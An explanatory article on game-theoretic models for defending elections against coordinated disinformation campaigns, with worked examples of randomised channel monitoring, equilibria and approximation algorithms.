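# Defending against coordinated disinformation on a limited budget: game-theoretic models of channel choice

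## What is the problem, and why is guarding the largest channel not enough?

Game-theoretic models of disinformation defence describe a contest over communication channels between an attacker, who spreads false messages, and a defender, who tries to limit the harm. The attacker can use only some of the channels, and the defender can protect only some of them. Each side's best choice of channels depends on the other's choice. Much of this work concerns elections, where one can measure the harm by counting the voters who switch candidates because of a false story.

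A channel is any route by which a message reaches an audience: a platform, an advertising slot, a chat group, a news site. Modellers define channels as broadly or narrowly as they need. In the central work of this literature, *Defending Elections Against Malicious Spread of Misinformation*, Wilder and Vorobeychik (2018) have advertising channels in mind, and in one version of their model each channel represents a demographic group. Attackers can also create their own channels. The operators of the Russian operation Doppelgänger registered look-alike domains for three news sites in May 2025 and held them in reserve for 17 months before using them against elections in the United States, Israel and France, according to *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a report by the threat-monitoring company Alethea.

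A defender can protect a channel by monitoring it closely enough to notice a campaign early, labelling false posts, filtering them (removing them or pushing them down in feeds and search results), or sending accurate information to the same audience as a counter-message. Monitoring does little good unless one of the other measures follows. Wilder and Vorobeychik mention labelling and counter-messages and treat both as giving each person on the channel some chance of being immune to the false story.

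Not every defender can do all of this. A platform can filter only its own service, while an election authority can act across platforms if the law lets it. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, for example, banned posting altered content about candidates on social media from 72 hours before the October vote until 24 hours after it (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). An interviewee told Courthouse News that the court can get content taken down in an hour or two, while an ordinary court might need a month. Fact-checkers cannot remove content, but they can publish corrections, which serve as counter-messages, or as labels if a platform agrees to attach them.

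Most fact-checking organisations are short of money and staff. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) covers 141 organisations in 71 countries, of which 74.5% had budgets under $500,000 in 2025, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38.3% had cut staff during the year. When asked where the false content they dealt with came from, 78.1% named Meta's platforms, 59.9% X and 59.1% TikTok, so many of these small teams must be covering several very large channels at once. Meta's own fact-checking programme supplied on average 34.3% of the organisations' revenue, so the owner of some of the largest channels also sets a good part of the defender's budget. The Duke Reporters' Lab's yearly count, *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), found 437 active fact-checking projects in June 2026. Ten projects had started during 2025 and more than thirty had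 stopped.

Public bodies in the United States have shrunk too. The FBI disbanded its task force on foreign influence operations, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections lead to midterm worries* (2025). By August 2026 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, which helps states secure their elections, had lost about a third of its workforce, as Landers (2026) reported in *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*. Attackers, meanwhile, have many channels to choose from. The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, logged 540 foreign manipulation incidents for 2025, involving some 10,500 accounts and websites on 19 platforms, and it does not claim that its record is complete (EEAS, 2026).

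### Coordinated campaigns

In a coordinated campaign, several accounts or outlets push the same message under common direction while appearing independent. Much of the campaign's persuasive power comes from this apparent independence, because a reader who sees a story in five places may assume that five sources have confirmed it.

Platforms and researchers have not settled on one definition of coordinated disinformation. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, trace the usual definition to Facebook, which in 2018 introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. The EEAS defines the term similarly, with an emphasis on fake accounts. These definitions emphasize deception because coordination alone is often harmless, as when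 protesters organize or public authorities respond to an emergency. Platforms still judge the same campaign differently. Google and Twitter both classed Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda campaign against the Hong Kong democracy movement, as an influence or information operation. Reddit found the posts one-sided and poor in quality but did not consider them a violation of its rules. A campaign can therefore face defenses on one channel and none on another, even when the owners of both have seen it.

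A recent case is Matryoshka, also known as Operation Overload or Storm-1679, a pro-Kremlin operation that makes fake news videos under the logos of real media. *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), by the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describes how it posts on X, Bluesky, TikTok and Telegram and writes directly to fact-checkers, probably to waste their time. In *An old dog with no new tricks*, Maristany de las Casas (2026) counted 269 of its posts on X over 21 days ahead of the German state and municipal elections of September 2026. The posts accused candidates of offences ranging from vote-buying to organ harvesting. Most of the outlets they impersonated were German, yet only seven of the posts were in German.

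Nazari and Smirnova report in *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* that a seed account publishes a video and tags several media organisations, and other accounts then like and repost it so that it looks popular. The accounts typically go dormant after a single item. On Bluesky the operators also hijacked real people's accounts. In The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026), one user says she was on holiday when her account posted a video tying Ukraine to an attempt on President Trump's life. Researchers at Clemson University link the campaign to the Social Design Agency, a Russian company, but Nazari and Smirnova call the operators unknown.

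Platforms differ in how quickly they remove Matryoshka's posts. Nazari and Smirnova found that Bluesky now generally removes them before many people see them. Six videos aimed at the Swedish election appeared on X on 18 August 2026 and were still there on 22 August, though X had removed them by 24 August. The harm was probably small on both platforms. Posts about Sweden showed between 133,000 and 211,000 views each, but the operation's own amplifiers seem to account for a substantial share of those views. Matryoshka is better evidence of how a campaign spreads itself across channels than of how many people it persuades.

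X also accounts for 88% of the instances of this kind of material recorded in the EEAS data, though the EEAS attributes this partly to X's data being easier to obtain. A defender with only one team would be tempted to keep it on the channel that looks biggest.

### A game with two channels

Suppose there are two channels. The larger reaches 60 people whom the false message could persuade, and the smaller reaches a different 40. The attacker and the defender each pick one channel without knowing the other's choice. If they pick the same channel, the message persuades nobody. Otherwise, it persuades all 60 or all 40 of the people on the attacker's channel.

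The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so this is a *zero-sum game*. A *pure strategy* is a fixed choice of channel. A *best response* is the choice that does best against a given opposing strategy.

If the defender always guards the larger channel, the attacker's best response is to use the smaller one, and the defender loses 40. Always guarding the smaller channel loses 60, so no pure strategy can guarantee the defender a loss below 40. No pair of pure strategies is stable either. When the defender guards the larger channel, the attacker moves to the smaller one, the defender follows, the attacker moves back to the larger one, and the cycle repeats.

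The way out is a *mixed strategy*, a random choice made with set probabilities. Let p be the probability that the defender guards the larger channel. An attack on the larger channel succeeds only when the guard is on the smaller one, which happens with probability 1 − p. An attack on the smaller channel succeeds with probability p. The expected harm, meaning the average over many rounds, is therefore

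attack on the larger channel: 60 × (1 − p)

attack on the smaller channel: 40 × p

The attacker will take whichever is greater. With a fair coin, p = 0.5, the two figures are 30 and 20, so the defender loses 30. That already beats the fixed guard by ten people. But the coin leaves the larger channel more attractive than the smaller, and the defender can do better by shifting some weight towards it. Raising p lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the worst case stops improving at the point where they meet:

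60 × (1 − p) = 40 × p

60 = 100 × p

p = 0.6

At p = 0.6 both attacks yield 24.

| Defender's plan | Harm if the attacker uses the larger channel | Harm if the attacker uses the smaller channel | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard the smaller channel | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Always guard the larger channel | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Toss a fair coin | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Guard the larger channel 60% of the time | 24 | 24 | 24 |

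The last row is the defender's *minimax strategy*, the one whose worst case is least bad. The defender can use it without predicting the attacker's choice, because the average harm is 24 whatever the attacker does.

Now the attacker's side. Let q be the probability that the attacker uses the larger channel. If the defender guards the larger channel, only attacks on the smaller one succeed, and the expected harm is 40 × (1 − q). If the defender guards the smaller channel, the expected harm is 60 × q. The defender will take whichever is lower, so the attacker wants the lower of the two to be as high as possible, and that again happens where they meet:

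60 × q = 40 × (1 − q)

q = 0.4

The attacker uses the larger channel only 40% of the time (q = 0.4), even though it is more valuable, and the expected harm is again 24. Against the 60/40 guard, the attacker gets 24 from either channel, so every mix does equally well. But if the attacker chooses any mix other than q = 0.4, the defender can reduce the harm below 24 by switching to a fixed guard. For example, if the attacker used the larger channel 60% of the time, the defender could guard it permanently and hold the harm to 40 × 0.4 = 16.

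With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*. The expected harm at this equilibrium, 24, is the *value of the game*. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two calculations agree in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies.

A defender who relies on past incidents can go wrong. At equilibrium, 60% of attacks land on the smaller channel, which might seem a reason to move the guard there. But if the defender matched that rate by guarding the smaller channel 60% of the time, the larger channel would be unguarded 60% of the time, and the defender would face a loss of 60 × 0.6 = 36 once the attacker noticed.

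A real monitoring team can follow the minimax strategy by drawing each shift's assignment at random, with a 60% chance of guarding the larger channel and a 40% chance of guarding the smaller. This works even if the attacker knows the odds, as long as it does not learn the draw in time to act on it. A fixed rota with the same proportions, such as three days on the larger channel and two on the smaller, fails if the attacker works it out, because the attacker can always strike the unguarded channel. The average harm is then 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48, which is worse than always guarding the larger channel.

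Randomising reduces the loss more when the channels are closer in size. For channels of size a and b, with a the larger, the fixed guard loses b, and the same algebra gives the value of the game as a × b / (a + b). As a share of the fixed guard's loss, the reduction is b / (a + b), the smaller channel's share of the total audience. In the example, that is 40% of 40, or 16 people. If the channels reached 90 and 10 people, the best mix would reduce the loss only from 10 to 9, which would hardly justify moving a team around. With 50 and 50, the loss would fall from 50 to 25.

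The value is also only an average. The harm in any single round is 0, 40 or 60. Because the defender can guard only one of the two channels, even the best defence fails to block slightly more than half of attacks (52%) at equilibrium.

### Where the models came from

A game with two channels can be solved by hand. A defender who can protect 10 channels out of 100 has about 17 trillion pure strategies, and much of the research concerns how to find good mixed strategies without listing every pure one. This research draws on three older lines of work.

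Election control is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how an outsider might change the result of a vote by bribing voters, or by adding or removing voters or candidates. Most of this work took the attacker's side and examined how hard the manipulation is to compute. Yin, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2016) studied prevention in *Optimally protecting elections*. Their attacker shuts down whole groups of voters, for instance by a denial-of-service attack on a polling place, and their defender has limited resources to protect them. They showed that under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most votes wins, stopping a particular candidate from winning is computationally easy, meaning that an algorithm can solve the attacker's problem in time polynomial in the size of the election. Preventing such an attack is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is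 fast on every instance.

Yin and colleagues therefore used double oracle, which starts with a handful of strategies for each side and solves that small game. It then computes each side's best response to the other's current mix of strategies, adds those responses and solves the game again, until neither side can do better. Typically it uses only a small part of the full list of strategies. Computing the best responses is also NP-hard, so Yin and colleagues wrote both exact programs and faster heuristic ones. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the method scaled to elections of realistic size.

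The second source is security games, which are models for assigning a few guards to many physical targets when an adversary can watch the pattern before choosing where to strike. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began to randomise their checkpoints and dog patrols with software built on such a game. The software's developers were at the University of Southern California, where Wilder also worked at the time of the election paper.

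The third is advertising. Research on budget allocation studies how to divide a fixed advertising budget among channels to reach as many people as possible. As Wilder and Vorobeychik point out, this is exactly the attacker's problem without a defender, and efficient algorithms for several versions of it already existed. Earlier work had also modeled several advertisers competing for the same consumers as a game. That game has stable outcomes in pure strategies, meaning that each advertiser can settle on a fixed set of channels. When one player's only aim is to block the other, such outcomes may not exist, as in the example with the 60 and the 40.

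## How should the budget be split when each audience has one channel?

In the two-channel example, a guard stopped the false message completely, and an unguarded message persuaded everyone it could. Wilder and Vorobeychik drop both simplifications and let each side use several channels at once. Their model has n voters, m channels and two candidates: the one the attacker wants to win, and a rival. The attacker picks a set of channels S_a containing at most k_a channels, and the defender picks a set S_d containing at most k_d. The rest of the model describes the voters:

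- θ_v is 1 if voter v starts out preferring the rival, and 0 if v already supports the attacker's candidate.
- p_uv is the probability that the message makes voter v switch when the attacker sends it through channel u.
- q_uv is the probability that protecting channel u makes voter v immune to the message.

If channel u does not reach voter v, both probabilities are zero. The harm is the expected number of voters who switch to the attacker's candidate:

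f(S_d, S_a) = Σ_v θ_v · Π_{u in S_d} (1 − q_uv) · [1 − Π_{u in S_a} (1 − p_uv)]

Σ_v is a sum over all voters, and Π is a product over the channels in a set. The factor θ_v removes the voters who have no vote to switch. The first product is the probability that the defender fails to immunise the voter on any protected channel. The second product is the probability that all of the attacker's messages fail, so the square bracket is the probability that at least one succeeds.

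Suppose the attacker uses two channels to reach a voter who prefers the rival, with persuasion probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. Both messages fail with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.28. If the defender protects one channel that reaches this voter, with q_uv = 0.5, the voter switches with probability 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14. We can multiply these probabilities because the model treats the events as independent.

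In this formula, a voter whom the defender reaches on one channel becomes immune to the message on every channel. That fits a counter-message, which people can remember when they see the story elsewhere. It fits filtering less well, since removing a post from one platform doesn't protect someone who sees it on another. This difference between counter-messages and filtering doesn't matter when each voter has only one channel.

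The formula also counts switched votes regardless of who wins. An attacker who needs 100 votes gains as much from the 101st as from the 100th, and the defender, who is neutral between the candidates, has the same aim in a landslide as in a close race. This keeps the game zero-sum and the math manageable, but a real attacker would probably care much more about the close race.

### Why separate audiences simplify the problem

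Now suppose that each voter has exactly one channel. Wilder and Vorobeychik call this the disjoint case. Each product in the formula then has at most one factor that matters, and two numbers are enough to describe a channel:

w_u = Σ θ_v · p_uv, over the voters on channel u

s_u = Σ θ_v · p_uv · q_uv, over the same voters

w_u is the expected number of switchers when the attacker uses the channel and the defender leaves it open. s_u is how many of those switches the defender prevents by guarding it. The total harm is the sum of w_u over the attacked channels, minus the sum of s_u over the channels that are both attacked and guarded.

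This total is linear in each side's choice, so adding a channel changes it by a fixed amount, whatever other channels that side has chosen. This would not hold if audiences overlapped, because a second channel would reach some of the same people as the first.

A channel's w_u can be very different from the size of its audience. Suppose the message persuades one in five of the voters who prefer the rival. A channel with 300 members, all of whom prefer the rival, has w_u = 60. A channel with 1,000 members, 900 of whom already support the attacker's candidate, has w_u = 20. A defender who ranked channels by membership would put these two in the wrong order.

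Linearity also makes the defender's mixed strategy much easier to describe. If the defender guards channel u with probability x_u, and the attacker independently uses it with probability y_u, the expected harm is

Σ_u y_u · (w_u − x_u · s_u)

The x_u are called coverage probabilities. Two lotteries with the same coverage probabilities lead to the same expected harm, even if they combine the channels into different sets. With 100 channels, the defender therefore needs to find only 100 coverage probabilities, instead of one probability for every possible set. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) shows that the basic security games, in which the attacker strikes a single target, share this structure.

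### Three channels

Suppose three channels have w_u values of 60, 40 and 20. The attacker picks one channel, and protection works perfectly. With no defence, the attacker uses the largest channel and the harm is 60.

*Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives a method for games of this kind that is simple enough to do by hand. The method, called ORIGAMI, was developed for assigning air marshals to flights. It starts with no coverage and lowers the value of the attacker's best option step by step.

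With one monitoring team (k_d = 1), the defender first covers the 60 channel, since that is where the attacker would go. Covering it a third of the time brings its expected harm down to 60 × 2/3 = 40, level with the second channel. From then on the defender has to cover both and keep them level, because lowering only one would send the attacker to the other. Bringing both down to 20 would take coverage of 2/3 on the first and 1/2 on the second, which is more than one team can supply. The team's time runs out at some harm L above 20. Holding a channel of size w down to L takes coverage of 1 − L/w, so

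(1 − L/60) + (1 − L/40) = 1

L = 24

The defender covers the three channels 60%, 40% and 0% of the time, so adding the third channel doesn't change the split from the two-channel game. The defender leaves the third channel open because an attacker gets 20 from it, compared with 24 from either of the others. Guarding it would take time away from a channel the attacker prefers.

With two teams (k_d = 2), there is enough time to push the harm below 20, and the third channel needs coverage as well:

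(1 − L/60) + (1 − L/40) + (1 − L/20) = 2

L = 120/11, or about 10.9

With two teams, the coverage is 9/11, 8/11 and 5/11, or about 82%, 73% and 45%. The first team reduced the harm by 36, and the second reduces it by only about 13 more. At equilibrium, the attacker now uses the three channels with probabilities 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11, so more than half the attacks are on the smallest channel, which the attacker never used when there was one team.

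To turn the coverage probabilities into a work schedule, the defender should draw a pair of channels for the two teams, because teams that drew separately would sometimes get the same channel and waste a shift. The defender draws the 60 and the 40 with probability 6/11, the 60 and the 20 with probability 3/11, and the 40 and the 20 with probability 2/11. Adding the probabilities of the pairs that contain each channel gives back 9/11, 8/11 and 5/11. Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that such a lottery always exists if no coverage probability exceeds 1 and they sum to the number of teams. Xu sets out a result showing that a defender with 100 channels needs at most 101 different sets in the lottery.

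### When protection works only half the time

Labels and corrections do not immunise everyone. Let q_uv be 0.5 for every voter, so that a guarded channel still yields half its harm. With one team, the expected harm on a channel of size w is now w × (1 − x/2), and holding it to L takes twice the coverage as before:

2 × (1 − L/60) + 2 × (1 − L/40) = 1

L = 36

The coverage is 80%, 20% and 0%. Weaker protection makes the optimal plan more concentrated, because bringing the 60 channel down to 40 now takes two thirds of the team's time instead of one third, which leaves little for the second channel.

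Randomising also helps less. Always guarding the largest channel would lose 40 people, because the attacker would move to the second, so the best mix saves only 4 more people, compared with 16 before. If protection worked less than a third of the time, the 60 channel would yield more than 40 even if it were always guarded. The attacker would stay there, and the defender would do best to guard it all the time. Randomising the choice of channel is therefore useful only if the countermeasure works reasonably well.

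Adding a second team with the same half-effective protection reduces the harm to 30. The defender now guards the 60 channel all the time, but an attack there still does 30 in harm. Guarding the 40 channel half the time lowers its expected harm to 30 as well, so the rest of the second team's time cannot reduce the harm further.

| Teams | Protection works | Coverage of the 60, 40 and 20 channels | Expected harm |
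|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0%, 0%, 0% | 60 |
| 1 | always | 60%, 40%, 0% | 24 |
| 2 | always | 82%, 73%, 45% | 10.9 |
| 1 | half the time | 80%, 20%, 0% | 36 |
| 2 | half the time | 100%, 50%, 0%, with half a team to spare | 30 |

### When the attacker uses several channels

The levelling method relies on the attacker choosing a single channel. If the defender again has perfect protection and one team, but the attacker can use two channels (k_a = 2), the 60/40 split loses 24 on each of the two larger channels, 48 in all. The defender does slightly better with coverage of 2/3 and 1/3, which leaves expected harms of 20, 26.7 and 20. The attacker takes the middle channel and one of the others, for a total of 46.7.

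The harms are no longer equal, and the attacker uses the middle channel every time. The defender can still work this out by hand for three channels, but needs an algorithm when there are 100 channels and the attacker can use 20 of them.

### Follow the Perturbed Leader

Wilder and Vorobeychik use Follow the Perturbed Leader, an algorithm from Kalai and Vempala's *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (2005) that resembles a method James Hannan devised in the 1950s. A computer simulates the game over many rounds and chooses for both sides, as follows.

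1. Pick any starting set of channels for each side.
2. For each channel, add up how many voters the defender would have saved by guarding it in all the earlier rounds. A round adds s_u if the attacker used the channel in that round, and nothing otherwise.
3. Add a random number to each channel's total, drawn afresh every round from between zero and a fixed upper limit.
4. Let the defender guard the k_d channels with the highest totals.
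5. Do the same for the attacker, using the number of voters each channel would have yielded against the defender's earlier sets: w_u for each round in which the defender left it open, and w_u − s_u for each round in which the defender guarded it. The attacker uses the k_a channels with the highest totals.
6. Record both sets and repeat from step 2.

Anyone programming this from the paper should follow its prose, because a comment in Wilder and Vorobeychik's pseudocode describes the selected entries as the smallest. A defender who took that comment literally would guard the channels the attacker uses least.

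The defender's mixed strategy is to pick one of the simulated rounds at random and guard the same channels as in that round. In the three-channel game with one team, the defender would settle into guarding the largest channel in about 60% of simulated rounds, the second in about 40% and the third in almost none.

The "leader" in the name is the choice that would have done best so far, and the random numbers are the perturbation. Kalai and Vempala show why the perturbation matters with a small example that has two options, A and B. In the first round, A has a loss of 0 and B has a loss of ½. After that, a loss of 1 falls on each in turn, starting with A. A player who always follows the leader picks the wrong option in every later round and loses 1 each time, while sticking to either option would have lost about half as much. An opponent who can predict the leader can always arrange this, and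 the noise makes prediction harder. Too much noise, however, makes the player slow to react when one option really is better.

(If both sides follow the leader without noise, the method is called fictitious play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it does converge in zero-sum games, but her guarantee on the speed is far too weak to be useful for games of this size.)

### Why the simulated rounds lead to an equilibrium

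A player's regret is how much better the best single fixed choice would have done than the player did over the same rounds. Follow the Perturbed Leader is a no-regret algorithm, meaning that its regret per round, averaged over its random draws, shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does.

Suppose the simulation has run long enough that each side's regret is at most r voters per round, and let A be the average harm over all rounds.

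Since the attacker has little regret, no fixed set of channels would have done more than A + r harm on average against the defender's past choices. So if the defender picks one of those past choices at random, the expected harm is at most A + r, even if the attacker knows what all of them were.

The defender also has little regret, so no fixed set of guarded channels would have brought the average harm below A − r. An attacker who draws at random from the attacker's record of past choices therefore does at least A − r harm on average, whichever channels the defender guards. This means the value of the game is at least A − r.

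The defender's worst case is therefore at most 2r above the value of the game. For example, if A is 24 and r is half a voter, the value is at least 23.5 and the defender's worst case is at most 24.5. The same reasoning applies to the attacker. Neither side can gain more than 2r by changing only its own strategy, so the pair of records is an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, with ε = 2r. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) used learning in repeated play in the same way to obtain a simple proof of von Neumann's theorem.

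### How many rounds it takes

Wilder and Vorobeychik bound each side's regret per round by n√k / √T, where T is the number of rounds and k is the larger of k_a and k_d. Setting twice this amount equal to ε and solving for T gives their theorem:

T = 4n² · max(k_a, k_d) / ε²

For 500 voters, a larger budget of 20 channels and an error of 5 voters, that is 4 × 250,000 × 20 / 25 = 800,000 rounds. Each round only adds up totals and picks the highest, so a computer runs them quickly.

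The figure is an order-of magnitude estimate. Kalai and Vempala's general bound has a larger constant and would require about 6.4 million rounds for the same error. But both bounds are for the worst case, and the simulation may well get close to equilibrium much sooner. One can check by computing each side's best response to the other's record, since the value of the game must lie between the two resulting harms. With separate audiences, each best response consists of picking the highest-scoring channels.

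Halving the error quadruples the bound on the number of rounds. The size of the electorate matters less than the n² suggests, because the bound depends on the error as a share of n. With 20 channels, the bound is 800,000 rounds for an error of 1% of voters, whether there are 500 voters or five million. For an error of 0.1%, which is closer to what a tight election would require, it is 80 million.

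Even an error of 1% of voters, or 5 out of 500, may be too large. If half of the voters prefer the rival and the message persuades one in ten of them, an attacker who used every channel against no defence would switch only 25 votes. An error of 5 would be a fifth of that, so the defender would want an error of perhaps a quarter of a voter, which is 1% of 25. The regret bound depends on the most harm possible in a round, which here is 25, so the defender can replace n with 25 and the formula again gives 800,000.

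When audiences are separate, the defender can also find the exact minimax strategy by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that off-the-shelf software handles. Xu cites a result by Immorlica and colleagues that allows this for zero-sum games in which both sides' mixed strategies have a short description, here the coverage probabilities. For 100 channels the program has about 200 unknowns, and most defenders with separate audiences would probably be better off solving it than running 800,000 simulated rounds. Simulated learning is more useful when audiences overlap, because the harm is then no longer linear and the small linear program no longer applies.

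## What changes when people can be reached through several channels?

Many people follow the news in more than one place, so the audiences of two channels usually overlap. Wilder and Vorobeychik call this the nondisjoint case. This case needs a different algorithm, with a weaker guarantee, because the total harm is no longer a sum of separate amounts for each channel.

Suppose a false message could persuade 100 voters, 50 in the east of a country and 50 in the west, and four channels reach them:

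| Channel | Eastern voters | Western voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| National platform | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Video app | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Eastern news site | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Western news site | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The platform and the app are the two largest channels, but they have 50 users in common. An attacker with a budget of two channels who picks them reaches only 65 people, because the app adds 5 to the platform's 60. Choosing the platform and either news site reaches 80. Choosing the two news sites, which are the smallest channels, reaches all 100.

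The defender can make the same mistake. Suppose the attacker uses all four channels and protection always works. Under the payoff formula, a voter immunised on one channel is immune on all of them. Guarding the two largest channels therefore leaves 35 voters exposed, while guarding the two news sites leaves none.

Both sides face diminishing returns from adding channels. The app adds 55 people on its own but only 5 once the platform is in the set. A function is *submodular* if adding a channel to a set never increases its value by more than adding that channel to a subset would. The harm is submodular in the attacker's channels for any fixed defence, and the number of voters saved is submodular in the defender's channels for any fixed attack.

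The defender's diminishing returns depend on the assumption that immunity carries over from one channel to another. Filtering can have increasing returns instead. If a voter is certain to see a story on both the platform and the app, removing it from one still leaves the voter exposed, so all the benefit comes from the second removal. In a less extreme case, the attacker reaches the voter from the last section on two channels, with persuasion probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 and a total risk of 0.28. A counter-message that works half the time lowers the risk to 0.14, while a filter that removes the story from the second channel half the time lowers it only to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The guarantees below rely on diminishing returns, so they cover counter-messages, and labels that people remember on other channels, but not filtering.

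### Why there is no fast exact method

Wilder and Vorobeychik prove that the defender's problem is hard by showing that it contains a well-known hard problem, maximum coverage. In maximum coverage, one has a collection of sets and must choose k of them that together contain as many elements as possible. Any such problem can be rewritten as an election game:

1. Create a channel for each set and a voter for each element. A channel reaches a voter if the set contains the element.
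2. Let every voter prefer the rival, and let both the message and the protection always work (p = 1 and q = 1).
3. Give the attacker enough budget for all the channels, and give the defender k.

The attacker loses nothing by using every channel, so every voter receives the message. The harm is then the number of voters whom no guarded channel reaches. To minimise it, the defender guards the k channels that together reach the most voters, which is the maximum coverage problem. Randomising doesn't help, because an average over several choices cannot beat the best of them.

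Feige proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always get more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage, a result cited in Sviridenko, Vondrák and Ward's *Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature* (2013). Wilder and Vorobeychik conclude that the defender's problem is APX-hard, which means that fast algorithms can't get arbitrarily close to the optimum in the worst case.

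The same construction gives a stronger hardness result when the defender measures success by the harm that remains. If some k channels reach everyone, the least possible harm is zero, so an algorithm guaranteed to keep harm within any fixed multiple of the minimum would have to find a defence with zero harm. This would settle whether k sets can cover everything, which is NP-hard. So no fast algorithm can stay within a fixed multiple on every instance without some other allowance. Wilder and Vorobeychik allow their algorithm a small additive error and a larger budget.

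### The attacker's side of the algorithm

As with Follow the Perturbed Leader, a computer plays both sides for many rounds, and the defender's record of past sets becomes the mixed strategy. But finding a best response is now NP-hard for each side, so both have to use approximations.

For the attacker, the algorithm stores only the marginal probability, x_u, of using each channel u. These probabilities determine the expected harm when channels have separate audiences, but not when audiences overlap. Suppose a voter is on two channels, the attacker uses each half the time, and the message always works. The message reaches the voter with probability 0.75 if the attacker chooses each channel independently, but with probability 1 if the attacker always uses exactly one of the two.

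The algorithm assumes separate coins. The expected harm is then the *multilinear extension* of the payoff:

F(x | S_d) = Σ_v θ_v · Π_{u in S_d} (1 − q_uv) · [1 − Π_u (1 − x_u · p_uv)]

The second product now runs over all channels, and x_u · p_uv is the chance that the attacker uses channel u and the message works there. F is called multilinear because it is linear in each x_u when the others are fixed. Flipping a separate coin for each channel will sometimes select more than k_a channels, but this gives the attacker no real advantage, because we know from rounding methods that some set of at most k_a channels does at least as much harm as the coin flips do on average.

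The attacker then improves x by following the gradient, which has one slope per channel. A channel's slope is the rate at which harm grows as the attacker uses it more, with each voter weighted by the probability that the attacker's other channels all miss that voter. Suppose the attacker in the four-channel example uses every channel with probability 0.5 and no channel is guarded. Of the platform's 60 users, 50 are also on the app and a news site, and the probability that both of those channels miss them is 0.25. The remaining 10 are also on one news site, which misses them with probability 0.5. The platform's slope is therefore 50 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.5 = 17.5. The same calculation gives 15 for the app, 26.25 for the eastern site and 28.75 for the western site.

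The update adds a small multiple of the slopes to the probabilities and then moves to the nearest point that respects the budget. With a multiple of 0.01, one step takes the four probabilities from 50% each to about 46%, 43%, 54% and 57%, so the attacker is already shifting towards the two smallest channels. Wilder and Vorobeychik also analyse a version that multiplies the probabilities instead of adding to them. Its theoretical speed is better when there are many channels, but they find that the additive version tends to do better in practice.

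This method of small improvements can end at a plan that no further small shift makes more harmful, even though a very different plan would do more harm. Such a plan is called a local optimum, and it always does at least half as much harm as the best plan. To see why, let x be the local optimum and y the best plan.

1. Suppose the attacker adds all of y's probabilities on top of x's (stopping at 1). Because returns diminish, the extra harm is at most the slopes at x multiplied by y's probabilities.
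2. That amount is no larger than the slopes multiplied by x's own probabilities. Otherwise a small shift from x towards y would increase the harm, and x would not be a local optimum.
3. The slopes multiplied by x's own probabilities come to at most F(x), because the first bit of probability on each channel did at least as much harm as the last bit.

The two plans together therefore do at most 2F(x), and y alone cannot do more than the two together.

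In the simulation the defence changes every round, so the attacker's objective changes too. Over many rounds, the attacker's average harm is still at least half of what the best fixed set of channels would have done, minus a regret term that shrinks towards zero. Chen, Hassani and Karbasi (2018), in *Online Continuous Submodular Maximization*, had recently proved this for the additive update, and Wilder and Vorobeychik's proof covers both versions of the update.

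### The defender's side

Each round, the defender responds to the attacker's current probabilities with a greedy algorithm. At each step, the defender guards the channel whose protection would save the most additional voters, continuing until the budget runs out.

Greedy selection saves at least 63% as many voters as the best set of k_d channels would. Suppose the best set would save 100 voters and the greedy set so far saves 40. Adding all of the best channels would close the gap of 60, so at least one of them must close 60/k_d or more. Each greedy pick therefore closes at least 1/k_d of the remaining gap. After k_d picks, at most 1/e of the original gap, about 37%, is left.

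The greedy defender can still do badly at limiting harm. If the attacker uses all four channels and protection is perfect, the greedy defender first guards the platform, which saves 60 people, and then a news site, which brings the total to 80. The best pair of channels would save 100, so the greedy choice achieves 80% of the best possible saving but leaves a harm of 20 instead of zero. Sviridenko and colleagues note an earlier result that simple greedy selection has no constant-factor guarantee for minimisation problems of this type.

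A third pick solves the problem in this example, because the defender adds the other news site and the harm falls to zero. Wilder and Vorobeychik's remedy is the same in general. After ℓ picks, the gap is at most e^(−ℓ/k_d) times the best saving, and the best saving is at most n, the number of voters. To bring the gap down to ε voters, the defender needs

n · e^(−ℓ/k_d) = ε

ℓ = k_d · ln(n/ε)

That is where the enlarged budget comes from. The logarithm grows slowly with the electorate, but it multiplies the whole budget.

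### What the guarantee is worth

Let τ be the value of the game when the defender has k_d channels. The final theorem combines the two halves, with greedy selection run to an accuracy of ε/4.

In every round, the defender's set is within ε/4 of the best response that k_d channels allow. No attacker plan can force more than τ out of a defender who responds optimally, so the average harm over the rounds is at most τ + ε/4. The attacker's average is also at least half of what the best fixed set would have achieved, minus regret, and enough rounds bring the regret down to ε/4. So no fixed set of channels does more harm against the defender's record than

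2 × (τ + ε/4 + ε/4) = 2τ + ε

With the enlarged budget, the defender's expected loss is thus at most twice the optimum plus ε, where the optimum is the expected loss of an optimal defender with the original budget.

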